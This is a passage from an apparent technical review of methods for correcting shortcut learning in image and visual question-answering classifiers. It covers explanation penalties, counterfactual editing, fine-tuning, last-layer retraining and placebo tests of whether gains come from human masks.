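The plant images are the sugar beet leaves with a misleading background. Heo and colleagues replaced the background in the test images with a constant value, so methods that trained on altered backgrounds had an advantage. When they tested the networks with strong random noise in the background, worst-group accuracy was 22.0% without correction, 34.8% with the gradient penalty and 50.8% with both PGD-Ex and the penalty.

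A smaller test used photographs from six ImageNet classes, with masks marking the irrelevant regions. The gradient penalty alone cut ordinary accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, while combining it with PGD-Ex cut accuracy only to 94.6%. With noise added to the irrelevant regions, accuracy fell to 87.5% for the uncorrected network and 93.8% for the network trained with both methods.

Ghitu and colleagues call this work the closest to their own. They object that existing methods leave explanations open to manipulation through small changes to the input, which makes the explanations an unreliable training signal.

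### The trade-off on skin photographs

The ISIC averages don't show the large changes within the groups. The last column of this table is the mean of two accuracies, one on unpatched benign lesions and one on cancers, none of which have patches.

| Method | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Cancer | Mean without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
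| PGD-Ex | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| IBP-Ex | 68.4 | 98.5 | 67.7 | 68.1 |
| PGD-Ex + gradient penalty | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 70.0 |

The gradient penalty raised accuracy on unpatched benign lesions by 11 points and lowered it on cancers by 16, though the cancer figure has a standard deviation of 11 points. Some loss on cancers is expected, because a network that relies on patches can treat the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer. That rule is correct for every cancer in the data and wrong for about half of the benign lesions. Removing it makes the network call more unpatched lesions benign, including some that are cancers.

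The mean is therefore a better measure of whether the network improved at telling lesions apart. It fell by 2.6 points with the gradient penalty and rose by 2.2 with the combination, so most of the change in the individual groups came from a shift towards "benign". In screening, that shift would lead to more missed cancers, which a higher worst-group accuracy wouldn't make up for.

Heo and colleagues also replaced the patches in benign test images with a skin-like colour. This measures reliance on the patches directly because the lesions stay the same. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% with PGD-Ex, from 98.5% to 81.6% with IBP-Ex and from 99.6% to 82.5% with IBP-Ex and the gradient penalty. The networks evidently still used the patches, even though training had perturbed those pixels. The results varied too much between runs (standard deviations of 10 to 17 points) to rank the methods with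 confidence.

### When many features carry the shortcut

Random noise works badly when many irrelevant features carry the same information. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model that predicts a number y. Each of D irrelevant features equals y exactly in the training data, while the one relevant feature equals y plus random error with a variance of 1/K. After training with Avg-Ex, the weights are:

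- 1/(D + K) on each irrelevant feature
- K/(D + K) on the relevant feature

The irrelevant features together receive D/(D + K) of the weight. With K = 10, their share is 0.09 for one irrelevant feature, 0.50 for ten and 0.91 for a hundred. Avg-Ex adds separate noise to each feature, and a model can cancel most of it by averaging across features. The average of ten irrelevant features has a noise variance of 1/10, the same as the relevant feature's error. The average of a hundred has a variance of 1/100, so it is a better predictor than the relevant feature.

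For simplicity, the proof sets the variance of the added noise to 1. For a general variance σ², the same calculation gives a share of D/(D + Kσ²), so noise with a variance of 100 would cut the share for a hundred features from 0.91 to 0.09. The proof also leaves out the loss on the original, noise-free examples, which is part of Avg-Ex. Restoring it with equal weight raises the share for ten features from 0.50 to 0.67, which makes the problem worse, because the irrelevant features are perfect predictors in those examples.

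The problem also depends on adding separate noise to each feature. If a counterexample changes a whole patch to a single random shade, all its pixels receive the same noise and averaging can't remove it. In the linear model with a noise variance of 1, the irrelevant share then stays at 0.09 however many pixels the patch has. PGD-Ex also avoids the problem in a linear model, since it can push all the irrelevant features in the same harmful direction.

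That fits the results on Decoy MNIST, where half of each image is irrelevant and every pixel in that half reveals the label. Avg-Ex scored 29.5%, compared with 67.6% for PGD-Ex. Heo and colleagues use the linear example to explain the limits of robust training in general, but it applies only to Avg-Ex. PGD-Ex's remaining errors probably occur because its search for the worst input change is imperfect in a deep network.

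### Counterfactuals from generative models

All these methods need a mask, so they can't correct a shortcut such as the size of an object, which has no separate region. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use edited images as both the explanation and the new training data. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), repeats four steps:

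1. A generative model edits a training image until the classifier changes its prediction. The result is a counterfactual.
2. A teacher, who can be a person, compares the two images and judges whether the edit changed the real evidence for the class.
3. If it didn't, the edited image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set.

This could supply the examples missing from CAIPI's counterexamples in the skin case. The generator could change the prediction for a malignant lesion to "benign" by adding a patch. A dermatologist would see that the lesion was the same, and the image would be added to the training set as a malignant lesion with a patch. The dermatologist wouldn't need to know about the shortcut in advance or draw a mask.

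Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five datasets. In the first, the brightness of the background predicts the brightness of a square. The next two use celebrity portraits. In one, a copyright tag predicts smiling, and in the other, the person's sex predicts blond hair. The fourth, Camelyon17, contains tissue images in which the hospital predicts cancer. The fifth contains images of follicles from tests of chemicals on rats. The task is to tell early follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells, but size alone gives the right answer for 82% of them. The table gives the average accuracy over four groups, defined by class and shortcut. "Unguided edits" come from the same generative model but are made without regard to the classifier, and RR-ClArC is the penalty on concept directions.

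| Dataset | No correction | Unguided edits | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 54.9 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 63.1 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Unguided edits helped much less, so CFKD's gain didn't come just from more images. CFKD also worked when the shortcut matched the label in every training example, a case that methods that reweight rare groups can't handle.

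The comparison with other methods is not entirely fair, because CFKD's teacher in most of the experiments was another network, trained on data without the artificial shortcut. Someone with such data could train the classifier on it directly. Bender and colleagues point out that the competing methods had perfect labels for the shortcut, while CFKD had none. They tested human feedback only on the squares, where it improved accuracy, though less than the network teacher did. A teacher that answered at random reduced accuracy to chance, because many edited images then entered the training set with the wrong label.

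CFKD also depends heavily on its generator, because the teacher can reject a shortcut only if the generator edits it. On the squares, replacing the generator with an older one, ACE, removed the entire gain, although ACE worked almost as well on the smiling portraits.

Bender and colleagues decide when to stop by measuring the share of counterfactuals on validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes to the evidence. They use this measure instead of ordinary validation accuracy, which the shortcut can inflate.

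Other recent work alters inputs without human involvement. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for regions whose removal pushes the classifier towards a competing class. They fill these regions with a mixture of blurred, low-detail and average-coloured content, then train on the result with the original label. The classifier must learn to use the remaining evidence, such as a swan's wings when its head is hidden.

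With CLIP, a pretrained image model, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 77.1% on ImageNet and from 31.6% to 49.7% on drawings and other artistic versions of the same objects. With ResNet-101, accuracy fell by 0.1 points on ImageNet and rose by 1.6 points on the artistic versions. The results also depended on the explainer used to choose the regions. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a counterfactual version of Grad-CAM lowered CLIP's accuracy from 89.5% to 89.1%, while the researchers' own explainer raised it to 91.1% before they improved the filling.

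These results concern general robustness, but the method could strengthen a known shortcut. Chen and colleagues keep an altered image only if hiding the region weakens the prediction without changing it. A benign photograph with its lesion hidden and its patch still visible would pass this test if the classifier relied on patches. Training on it would teach the classifier to predict "benign" from the patch alone, which the Uncertainty loss penalises.

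## Updating a trained model and correcting it again

Most experiments on corrected explanations apply the correction from the first step of training. In practice, people often notice a shortcut only after training has finished, and sometimes only once the model is in use. They then have four main options:

- retrain from scratch, with the correction in the loss or the data throughout;
- fine-tune, which means starting from the trained parameters and continuing with the correction switched on;
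- keep most of the network fixed and retrain only its last layer;
- leave the parameters alone and suppress the feature whenever the model makes a prediction.

Each option usually needs less computation than the one before it. On Decoy MNIST, training with the penalty on input gradients took Friedrich and colleagues about 10 seconds per epoch (one pass through the data). Ten epochs of fine-tuning would therefore take a fifth as long as their usual 50 epochs from scratch. They note that complete retraining may be infeasible for large pretrained models. But the options that need less computation keep more of the original network, including what it learned about the shortcut.

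### A full cycle with plant scientists

Schramowski and colleagues chose to fully retrain their classifier of sugar beet leaves. They had 2,410 images of leaf discs on agar jelly, 1,906 of them from plants infected with a leaf-spot disease. Many images showed the same disc on different days, so they kept all images of a disc together when splitting the data. Otherwise the network could have succeeded by recognising individual discs.

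1. Train: the hyperspectral network's balanced accuracy of 99% looked suspicious, because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.
2. Inspect: the researchers computed Grad-CAM heatmaps for the test images and used a clustering algorithm to group similar ones. For healthy discs, the network used large areas of the leaf. For infected discs, it used the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. Measurements showed that the agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently.
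3. Correct: a plant physiologist decided that the background is never a valid reason. The researchers turned this rule into a mask for every image, with ones everywhere except on the leaf.
4. Retrain: they started again from the same initial parameters, with a penalty on the agar. Training took 200 to 280 epochs instead of 100.
5. Inspect again: the heatmaps now lay on the leaf, and for infected discs often on the spots themselves. The network also coped much better than before when the researchers replaced the agar in the test images.

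Clustering let the expert judge two strategies instead of thousands of heatmaps, and a single rule produced every mask. The cycle was simpler than a real one because the researchers simulated the interaction and went round only once. They chose the penalty weight by checking whether the heatmaps looked right, which partly explains the good heatmaps in the last step, so the test with replaced agar is better evidence.

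The same cycle failed on ordinary colour images. Schramowski and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 1,000, but none gave acceptable heatmaps in all five training runs. They point out that the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that colour images don't contain. A penalty can reduce a network's reliance on the agar, but the data must then contain enough other evidence for the network to use instead.

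In a smaller experiment, they corrected a classifier that sorted photographs into five classes. Only the horse pictures in its training data had a source tag in the corner. After the correction, the heatmaps moved off the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. If the horse pictures in the test set also had the tag, a successful correction would cause some of that loss, because the classifier would no longer use the tag to recognize horses.

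Schramowski and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which 106 participants watched a simulated model learn to classify tiny black-and-white images, with its accuracy rising from 50% to 100%. Trust that the model had learned the correct rule rose among participants who saw no explanations and among those who saw correct ones, but not significantly among those whose explanations came to reflect a wrong rule. An expert may therefore distrust an updated model with perfect accuracy if its heatmaps still highlight the agar.

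### Switching the correction on late

Friedrich and colleagues tested fine-tuning on Decoy MNIST and Decoy Fashion-MNIST. They trained networks for 50 epochs without correction, by which time the networks relied heavily on the grey squares. They then continued training with one of their six methods.

Friedrich and colleagues report that four methods restored test accuracy: penalties on input gradients (RRR), penalties on Grad-CAM heatmaps (RRR-G), HINT, which rewards the model for using the right evidence, and counterexamples (CE). CDEP and RBR did not restore it. HINT's success is surprising because it had left accuracy on the clothing pictures at 58% when applied from the start of training, and they don't discuss the difference.

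With RRR, the explanation penalty rose sharply after the switch, and accuracy fell sharply before rising just as fast. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the method needed more tuning. A penalty applied from the start of training is tiny at first and grows as the model becomes confident, but one added to a trained model is large immediately. In the two-class skin example, the penalty on a model that is 99% confident is about 380 times the prediction loss. With the penalty weight of 10 that Friedrich and colleagues used for RRR on Decoy MNIST, the ratio is about 3,800. The penalty then determines almost all of the first fine-tuning updates, which can damage what the model has learned about lesions.

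The same mismatch may explain why CDEP and RBR failed. Both had corrected the Decoy MNIST network when applied from the start of training, but only with very large penalty weights, and Friedrich and colleagues kept those weights when they applied the methods to the trained network. The failures may therefore be due more to the settings than to the methods. Still, they show that a setting that works from scratch can fail on a trained network.

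Friedrich and colleagues suggest capping the penalty at a fixed maximum or lowering the learning rate so that each training step is smaller. If the cap just replaces every value above the maximum with the maximum, the penalty is constant there and has no effect on training. Scaling the penalty down avoids this. Another option would be to start with a small penalty weight and raise it gradually, though they didn't test that.

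### Rare corrections in random batches

Corrections to a trained model usually arrive in small numbers, while the original training set may contain tens of thousands of examples. Training processes the data in small random batches, so most batches may contain no corrected example.

Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the data, to move their network away from the corner rule on the 5×5-pixel colour images. When they included some images with masks in every batch, 50 masks were enough.

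Much of the difference comes from how many masked images each batch contains. The figures imply a training set of about 20,000 images, and each batch held 256. With 1,000 masks, a random batch contains about 13 masked images on average. With 50 masks, the average is 0.64, and about 53% of batches contain none. On those batches the network trains on the prediction loss alone, which does nothing to discourage the corner rule.

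Raising the penalty weight only partly makes up for this, because the penalty's average effect on the network increases but still comes in occasional large updates. Ross and colleagues also used Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a penalty ten times larger doesn't produce a step ten times larger. Placing masked images in every batch gives a steadier signal. With eight per batch, for example, the 50 images would together appear about 625 times per epoch instead of 50.

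So much repetition could lead a network to achieve a low penalty on those 50 images but not on others. This was unlikely to matter for the colour images, where the corners are always in the same place. Patches in skin photographs vary in colour, size and position, so 50 masks might generalise less well.

### Forgetting and explanation replay

Fine-tuning on the corrected examples alone would avoid dilution, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it trains on new data. A common remedy is replay, which means storing some old examples and mixing them into later training.

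Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020), in *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, added explanations to the stored examples. Their method is also abbreviated RRR, but it is unrelated to the penalty by Ross and colleagues. It works in three steps:

1. After training on one group of classes, store a sample of the images together with the network's current heatmap for each.
2. While training on the next group, compute new heatmaps for the stored images.
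3. Add the absolute difference between the old and new heatmaps to the loss.

The extra storage is tiny. A 7×7 Grad-CAM heatmap from their main network takes up 196 bytes, compared with about 150,000 for the uncompressed image.

The tests used three collections of photographs and added new classes in 10 or 11 stages. The table gives the percent accuracy on all classes after the last stage, over three runs.

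| Training | Birds | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes only | 17.1 | – | 9.9 |
| Replay of images | 19.8 | 38.1 | 50.1 |
| Replay of images and heatmaps | 23.6 | 39.1 | 55.1 |
| All classes together | 35.6 | 80.0 | – |

Replaying the images accounts for most of the improvement on ImageNet, and the heatmaps add five points. On CIFAR-100, the final gain of one point is no larger than the standard deviation. Forgetting explains only part of the low accuracy on birds. The later bird classes had five training images each, and even a network trained on all classes together fell from 68.6% after the first stage to 35.6% after the last.

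The stored heatmaps slowed the drift in explanations but did not stop it. On the bird images, the heatmap's highest point fell on the bird in 58.5% of cases, against 54.0% when the researchers replayed only the images. For earlier classes, that share still fell by 15.6 percentage points as training continued, against 17.4 without stored heatmaps.

No person checked these heatmaps. They recorded whatever evidence the network used at the time, so replaying heatmaps from an uncorrected skin classifier would train it to keep using the patches. Protecting a correction would require storing either the person's masks or heatmaps computed after the correction had worked, which Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't test. As with other explanation penalties, a network can also keep the same heatmap, and so satisfy their loss, while changing what it relies on.

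Updating a model can introduce a new shortcut as well as weaken an old correction. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* addresses new shortcuts.

### Retraining the last layer or suppressing a feature

The last layer of a typical image network combines a list of internal features into class scores. Retraining only this layer takes little compute, because the features for each image stay the same and need to be computed only once. Retraining can reduce the weight on a feature that responds to patches, but if one feature responds to both patches and lesions, the last layer can't separate them.

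Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested last-layer retraining on UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which a network has to tell urban cars from country cars. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, such as an alley behind an urban car. Independently, an object beside the car, such as a fireplug or a cow, also matches in 95% of the images. Both shortcuts therefore point to the wrong type of car in only 0.25% of the training images.

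Li and colleagues compared last-layer retraining on resampled data with group reweighting, which retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups of images on which the network does badly. Both methods need labels that record which version of a shortcut each image contains. The table gives accuracy in percent, calculated from the drops Li and colleagues report. "Usual mix" means images mixed in the same proportions as in the training set.

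| Method | Shortcuts labelled | Usual mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Last layer | background | 97.4 | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
| Last layer | object | 97.4 | 78.3 | 88.8 | 32.5 |
| Last layer | both | 89.7 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 44.5 |
| Group reweighting | background | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
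| Group reweighting | object | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Group reweighting | both | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |

Even with labels for both shortcuts, last-layer retraining reached only 44.5% accuracy on images where both were misleading, below the 50% expected from guessing. Retraining the whole network reached 75.2%. Li and colleagues measure success by how far accuracy drops from its level on the usual mix of images, which makes last-layer retraining look better than it was. With both shortcuts labelled, its drops became smaller partly because accuracy on the usual mix fell by 8 points. Accuracy on images with one misleading shortcut also fell.

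Suppression changes even less of the model. Teso and colleagues describe FIND, a tool for text classifiers that shows a word cloud for each of the model's internal features, so a person can see how a feature behaves across the training set instead of in one example. If a spam filter has a feature that responds mainly to words like "love", the person can switch it off, and the model then predicts without it. As with last-layer retraining, a feature with mixed content is a problem, because switching it off removes the useful part too.

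Teso and colleagues also describe a method by Daly and colleagues that leaves the model unchanged and applies edited rules on top of it. A simpler model summarises the classifier as rules such as "approve if salary is above 50,000 and age is above 24". A person can change the age or delete a condition. When an edit affects a new case, the software alters the input to match the edit and checks whether the model's prediction changes. This works as a temporary fix, but results get worse when the edited rules differ too much from the model's behaviour. For larger changes, a related method, FROTE, generates new training examples that follow the edited rules and retrains the model on them.

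Edits of this kind are easy to undo, and Teso and colleagues list reversibility among the principles for correctable systems. But after several rounds of edits, the rules can contradict one another, and someone has to decide which rule takes priority.

### When the model moves to another shortcut

A successful correction removes one source of evidence, and the next most useful source may be another shortcut. On UrbanCars, for example, group reweighting with only the background labels raised accuracy from 82% to 92% on images with a misleading background but lowered it from 86% to 69% on those with a misleading object. With only the object labels, the pattern reversed. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

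In either case, the partial correction still raised accuracy from 28% to about 40% on images where both shortcuts misled the network. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on which combinations will occur in use.

Li and colleagues didn't test explanation penalties, so the size of the effect with such penalties is unknown, but the mechanism should be similar. If a penalty stops a network from using the background, the object beside the car still predicts the label in 95% of the training images, and no term in the loss penalizes the network for using that object more.

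The dark corners in the ISIC photographs may be a real example. The heatmaps highlighted them after Friedrich and colleagues penalised the patches. Friedrich and colleagues present this as a benefit of interactive correction because it revealed a possible second shortcut, but they didn't alter the corners to see whether predictions changed. The original network may have used the corners all along. Heatmaps normally show attribution relative to the strongest area, so removing that area can make the others look brighter even if the network uses them no more than before.

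Inspecting a network once can therefore miss shortcuts, and the result may also depend on when in training people inspect it. After one epoch of ordinary training on UrbanCars, the network's answers matched the background in 83% of validation images and the object in 61%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Methods that infer the shortcut from a partly trained network corrected for the background if they used the network from the first epoch, and for the object if they used the one from the second. In both cases, the other shortcut grew stronger.

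Continuing to train on old corrections helps prevent the model from returning to an earlier shortcut. The standard XIL loop does this by refitting the model to every correction collected so far. Fine-tuning only on the latest corrections removes that protection. The 2025 method of Bender and colleagues, which trains on edited images, also suits repeated correction. Each round produces new edits from the latest classifier and can reveal a second shortcut once the first is gone.

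When people know all the shortcuts, they can correct them together. Li and colleagues propose an ensemble of last layers, each trained on images with one kind of alteration, such as a swapped background or a swapped object. Another small classifier estimates which alteration a new image most resembles and weights the last layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the method scored 96.7% on the usual mix and 90.8% when both shortcuts misled the network. It needs no labels for individual images, but someone has to know each type of shortcut and have a way to alter it.

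Li and colleagues' results on ImageNet are less clear. Many training photographs of cartons contain a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to every test image cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures reduced reliance on texture but increased the watermark's effect on carton photographs from 30 to 36 percentage points. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs of cartons, so the increase is three images. Many of the other increases that they count as new moles are less than 10% of the original gap.

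### Searching for alternative rules in advance

People can look for the rules a network might switch to, rather than wait for the next shortcut to appear. Ross and colleagues devised a method for this, called find-another-explanation, that doesn't require a person to supply masks.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and compute its input gradients on the whole training set.
2. For each example, mark every input whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one.
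3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked inputs.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the masks and repeat.

The search ends when accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then compares the networks and chooses the one with the best reasons. Examples on which the networks disagree are worth reviewing more closely.

On the colour images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top-middle pixels. Only two rules work, so the third network had noisy explanations and low accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, the second network was as accurate as one trained on plain MNIST, even though no one had marked the grey squares. But by the last round, some networks were using the squares again. On posts about atheism and Christianity, the important words changed from round to round and test accuracy was unstable.

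The method penalises whatever features the previous network used, whether or not they were the right ones. If the first skin classifier relied on the lesion, the second would be pushed towards the patch. The method can also miss a shortcut whose input gradient is small. Each round requires training another network, and in the colour experiment the penalty weight had to rise from 1,000 to 1,000,000 for the third network.

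Users also can't rely on training accuracy to choose among the networks. In the dataset that combines measurements of iris flowers and breast tumours, the first network used the flower measurements as a shortcut and had the highest training accuracy. Later networks had lower training accuracy but did better on test data without the flower measurements.

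## Testing whether the gain came from the correction

Besides changing a model's explanations, an explanation penalty makes the training labels harder to fit, and fine-tuning with it adds training steps. Either effect could raise test accuracy no matter what the masks mark, so comparing a corrected model with an uncorrected one isn't enough to show that the gain came from the correction.

A placebo test separates these effects from the effect of the correction. Researchers repeat the training with the same loss and settings, but with masks over irrelevant or random parts of the input. If accuracy rises just as much, the gain didn't depend on what the person marked. CDEP failed this test on Decoy MNIST, where a meaningless rectangle worked almost as well as a correct mask.

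### Random cues in visual question answering

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran the best-known placebo test in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They examined two methods meant to make a network answer questions from the relevant part of a picture. Both use the gradient of an answer's probability to measure how sensitive that answer is to each region of the picture.

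HINT, in its original form, penalises the network when its ranking of the regions differs from the human one. Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), a 2019 method by Wu and Mooney, needs only a division into important and unimportant regions. It adds a penalty in two cases:

- The correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one.
- The region that matters most for the correct answer matters even more for a wrong answer.

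If the question is which animal is in the picture and the correct answer is "cow", SCR penalises the network if its answer depends more on the grass than on the cow, or if the cow's region raises the probability of "horse" more than that of "cow".

In the main benchmark, VQA-CPv2, the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test, so a network that guesses from the question alone does badly at test. In a related benchmark, VQAv2, the answer frequencies are the same in both. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned a trained network on the examples with human cues, which for HINT were 9% of the data. They then replaced the cues with three kinds of placebo. "Irrelevant" cues reverse the human scores, "fixed random" cues give each region a random score, and "changing random" cues draw new random scores in every epoch. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five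 runs.

| Training | VQA-CPv2, training | VQA-CPv2, test | VQAv2, training | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 84.0 | 40.1 | 83.4 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.7 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 73.5 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 73.0 | 59.5 |
| HINT, changing random | 71.9 | 48.1 | 72.9 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 77.9 | 61.3 |
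| SCR, irrelevant | 75.7 | 49.2 | 74.1 | 59.1 |
| SCR, fixed random | 70.0 | 49.1 | 78.0 | 61.4 |
| SCR, changing random | 69.6 | 49.2 | 78.1 | 61.5 |
| Penalty without cues | 78.0 | 48.9 | 80.1 | 62.6 |

On VQA-CPv2, the placebos worked as well as the human cues, even when the random scores changed every epoch, so the network had no consistent region to use. Tests found no significant difference between the versions of either method.

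Shrestha and colleagues also compared the versions question by question. HINT with human cues and HINT with a placebo were both right or both wrong on 90% to 92% of the test questions, and the figures for SCR were similar. They conclude that the versions don't work in fundamentally different ways. But HINT's two random versions agreed on 97% of questions, so the human cues probably changed some answers, though they didn't increase the number of correct ones.

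The human cues also had a small effect on which regions the networks used. Shrestha and colleagues count a correct answer as badly grounded if the region it is most sensitive to is not among the three most relevant ones. With human cues, 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's were badly grounded. These shares were the lowest for any version of each method but still very high. The rank correlation between HINT's sensitivity scores and the human scores was only 0.10, compared with 0.01 without correction and 0.05 to 0.06 with random cues.

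The experiment shows that the gains of HINT and SCR on VQA-CPv2 didn't depend on what people had marked. It is much weaker evidence about whether better grounding would help, because neither method improved grounding much.

### How a weaker fit can raise accuracy

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning that the penalty keeps the network from fitting the training data too closely. In VQA-CPv2, "no" is more common than "yes" among the training answers but less common among the test answers. Any penalty that makes the network answer "no" less often will therefore raise its test accuracy.

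The results for each type of question support this. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with HINT and human cues, and to 67.1% with changing random cues. On questions with a number as the answer, which often require finding and counting objects, it rose only from 12.0% to 13.8% with human cues. On all other questions it hardly changed, from 47.2% to 47.5%.

To test the idea further, they designed a penalty that uses no cues at all:

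L = L_prediction + λ L_zero

L_zero treats every possible answer as wrong, so it penalises correct predictions as well as incorrect ones. With L_zero applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the network reached 48.9%, about the same as with HINT and SCR.

This shows that a penalty that uses no visual information can produce the whole gain, but the formula doesn't fully explain how. Suppose 80% of the training answers to one type of question are "no" and 20% are "yes". A network that guesses from the question alone learns scores of 0.8 and 0.2. With λ = 1 and the penalty on every example, the total loss is lowest at half those values, 0.4 and 0.1, so the network still answers "no". The improvement probably depends on how the scores change during the short fine-tuning, which Shrestha and colleagues stopped after eight epochs.

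They also note that training accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points on VQA-CPv2, and argue that a truly grounded network would improve in both training and testing. That is too strict, because a network that gives up a shortcut should lose some accuracy on data where the shortcut works. The placebo results are much better evidence, since a successful correction wouldn't work equally well with random cues.

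Chest X-rays are another case where a reversed test can make a penalty look more effective than it is. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays taken from the front or the back. In the training data, 90% of the patients with pneumonia were X-rayed from one view, and the test set reversed this pattern. They measured AUC, the probability that the network gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

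The uncorrected network had an AUC of 0.20. GradMask, a penalty on input gradients outside the marked area, raised it to 0.49, a large gain that still left the network no better than guessing. The network had largely stopped using the view but had not learned to recognise pneumonia. With the penalty of Ross and colleagues, the AUC was 0.21. The best method reached 0.68 by training the network to have similar internal activations whether or not the pixels outside the marked area were shuffled. When view and disease were unrelated, none of the methods improved on the uncorrected network's 0.76.

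A shifted test set in which the shortcut is random avoids some of this problem. In a balanced two-class task, a network that uses only the shortcut scores far below 50% when the shortcut is reversed, so a network that guesses at random looks like an improvement. When the shortcut is random, both networks score 50%, and a network can score higher only by using other evidence.

### A method that needs real masks

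Ying and colleagues responded to the placebo results with VisFIS (Visual Feature Importance Supervision), which combines four losses with the ordinary one:

L = λ₁ L_prediction + λ₂ L_sufficiency + λ₃ L_uncertainty + λ₄ L_alignment + λ₅ L_invariance

Sufficiency and Uncertainty train the network on inputs with one part hidden, and Alignment and Invariance constrain its input gradients. The table gives percent accuracy on ordinary and shifted test data. The scenes are computer-generated, while GQA and VQA-HAT contain natural photographs.

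| Training | Scenes, ordinary | Scenes, shifted | GQA, ordinary | GQA, shifted | VQA-HAT, ordinary | VQA-HAT, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.4 | 36.8 | 51.8 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 28.8 |
| Random parts hidden | 71.7 | 39.1 | 51.6 | 31.7 | 38.0 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 71.3 | 38.0 | 51.4 | 32.0 | 36.9 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 71.5 | 37.3 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 37.2 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 | 43.8 | 54.8 | 34.9 | 38.8 | 31.2 |
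| VisFIS, random masks | 69.7 | 33.3 | 49.8 | 29.9 | 37.2 | 27.5 |

VisFIS raised accuracy on all six test sets, and replacing the human masks with random ones removed the gain on each. A second network, LXMERT, showed the same pattern on the scenes. These results show that human masks can add useful information to training, even though they did not contribute to the gains of HINT and SCR on VQA-CPv2.

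The size of the benefit depends on the comparison. On the shifted scenes, real masks beat random ones by 10.5 points. But random masks hurt performance, so the fairer comparison is with the best method without masks, which real masks beat by 4.7 points.

Ying and colleagues traced the harm by giving random masks to one loss at a time. Accuracy on the shifted scenes, 43.8% with all masks correct, changed as follows:

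- random masks for Sufficiency: 36.7%
- random masks for Alignment: 39.6%
- random masks for Uncertainty: 41.9%
- random masks for Invariance: 44.2%

A fixed random mask can hide the relevant objects in an example throughout training, while Sufficiency still trains the model to give the right answer. Hiding different random parts each time helps. A placebo can therefore perform worse than no masks and make a method look good by comparison, so the test also needs a version without masks.

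Invariance did just as well with random masks as with correct ones. Of the four losses, it is the closest to Ross and colleagues' original penalty, since both penalise attribution on parts marked as irrelevant. The other three losses still had correct masks in this test, so they may have already supplied the same information. Ying and colleagues didn't report results for Invariance alone with random masks.

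Dembinsky and colleagues retested the four losses in 2026 and found that their gains were not simply additive. They left training on deliberately uninformative masks to future work.

### Faulty cues

Wrong cues may also explain the weak results of HINT and SCR. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that these networks receive only a list of objects found by a detector, not the picture. Software marks an object as relevant if its box overlaps the area that a person or the dataset identifies as relevant.

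In Reich and Schultz's GQA data, only 30% of training questions came with all the objects needed to answer them. Matching by location marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, but only 2.6 of these also had the right content. Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training data and marked only objects that matched in both location and content. VisFIS then gained 3.3 points on the shifted test set, compared with 0.9 before. HINT went from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.1, and SCR from a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 1.2. On VQA-HAT, the same changes had no consistent benefit.

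Better cues explain only part of this improvement. With the missing objects added, switching from location matching to content matching raised shifted accuracy from 47.9% to 48.7% for VisFIS, from 46.2% to 46.6% for SCR, and from 46.4% to 46.5% for HINT. Cue quality made almost no difference to HINT, as the placebo test would suggest. Reich and Schultz compared accurate cues with looser ones rather than random ones, so some of their gains could still come from regularisation.

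### Do better explanations go with better answers?

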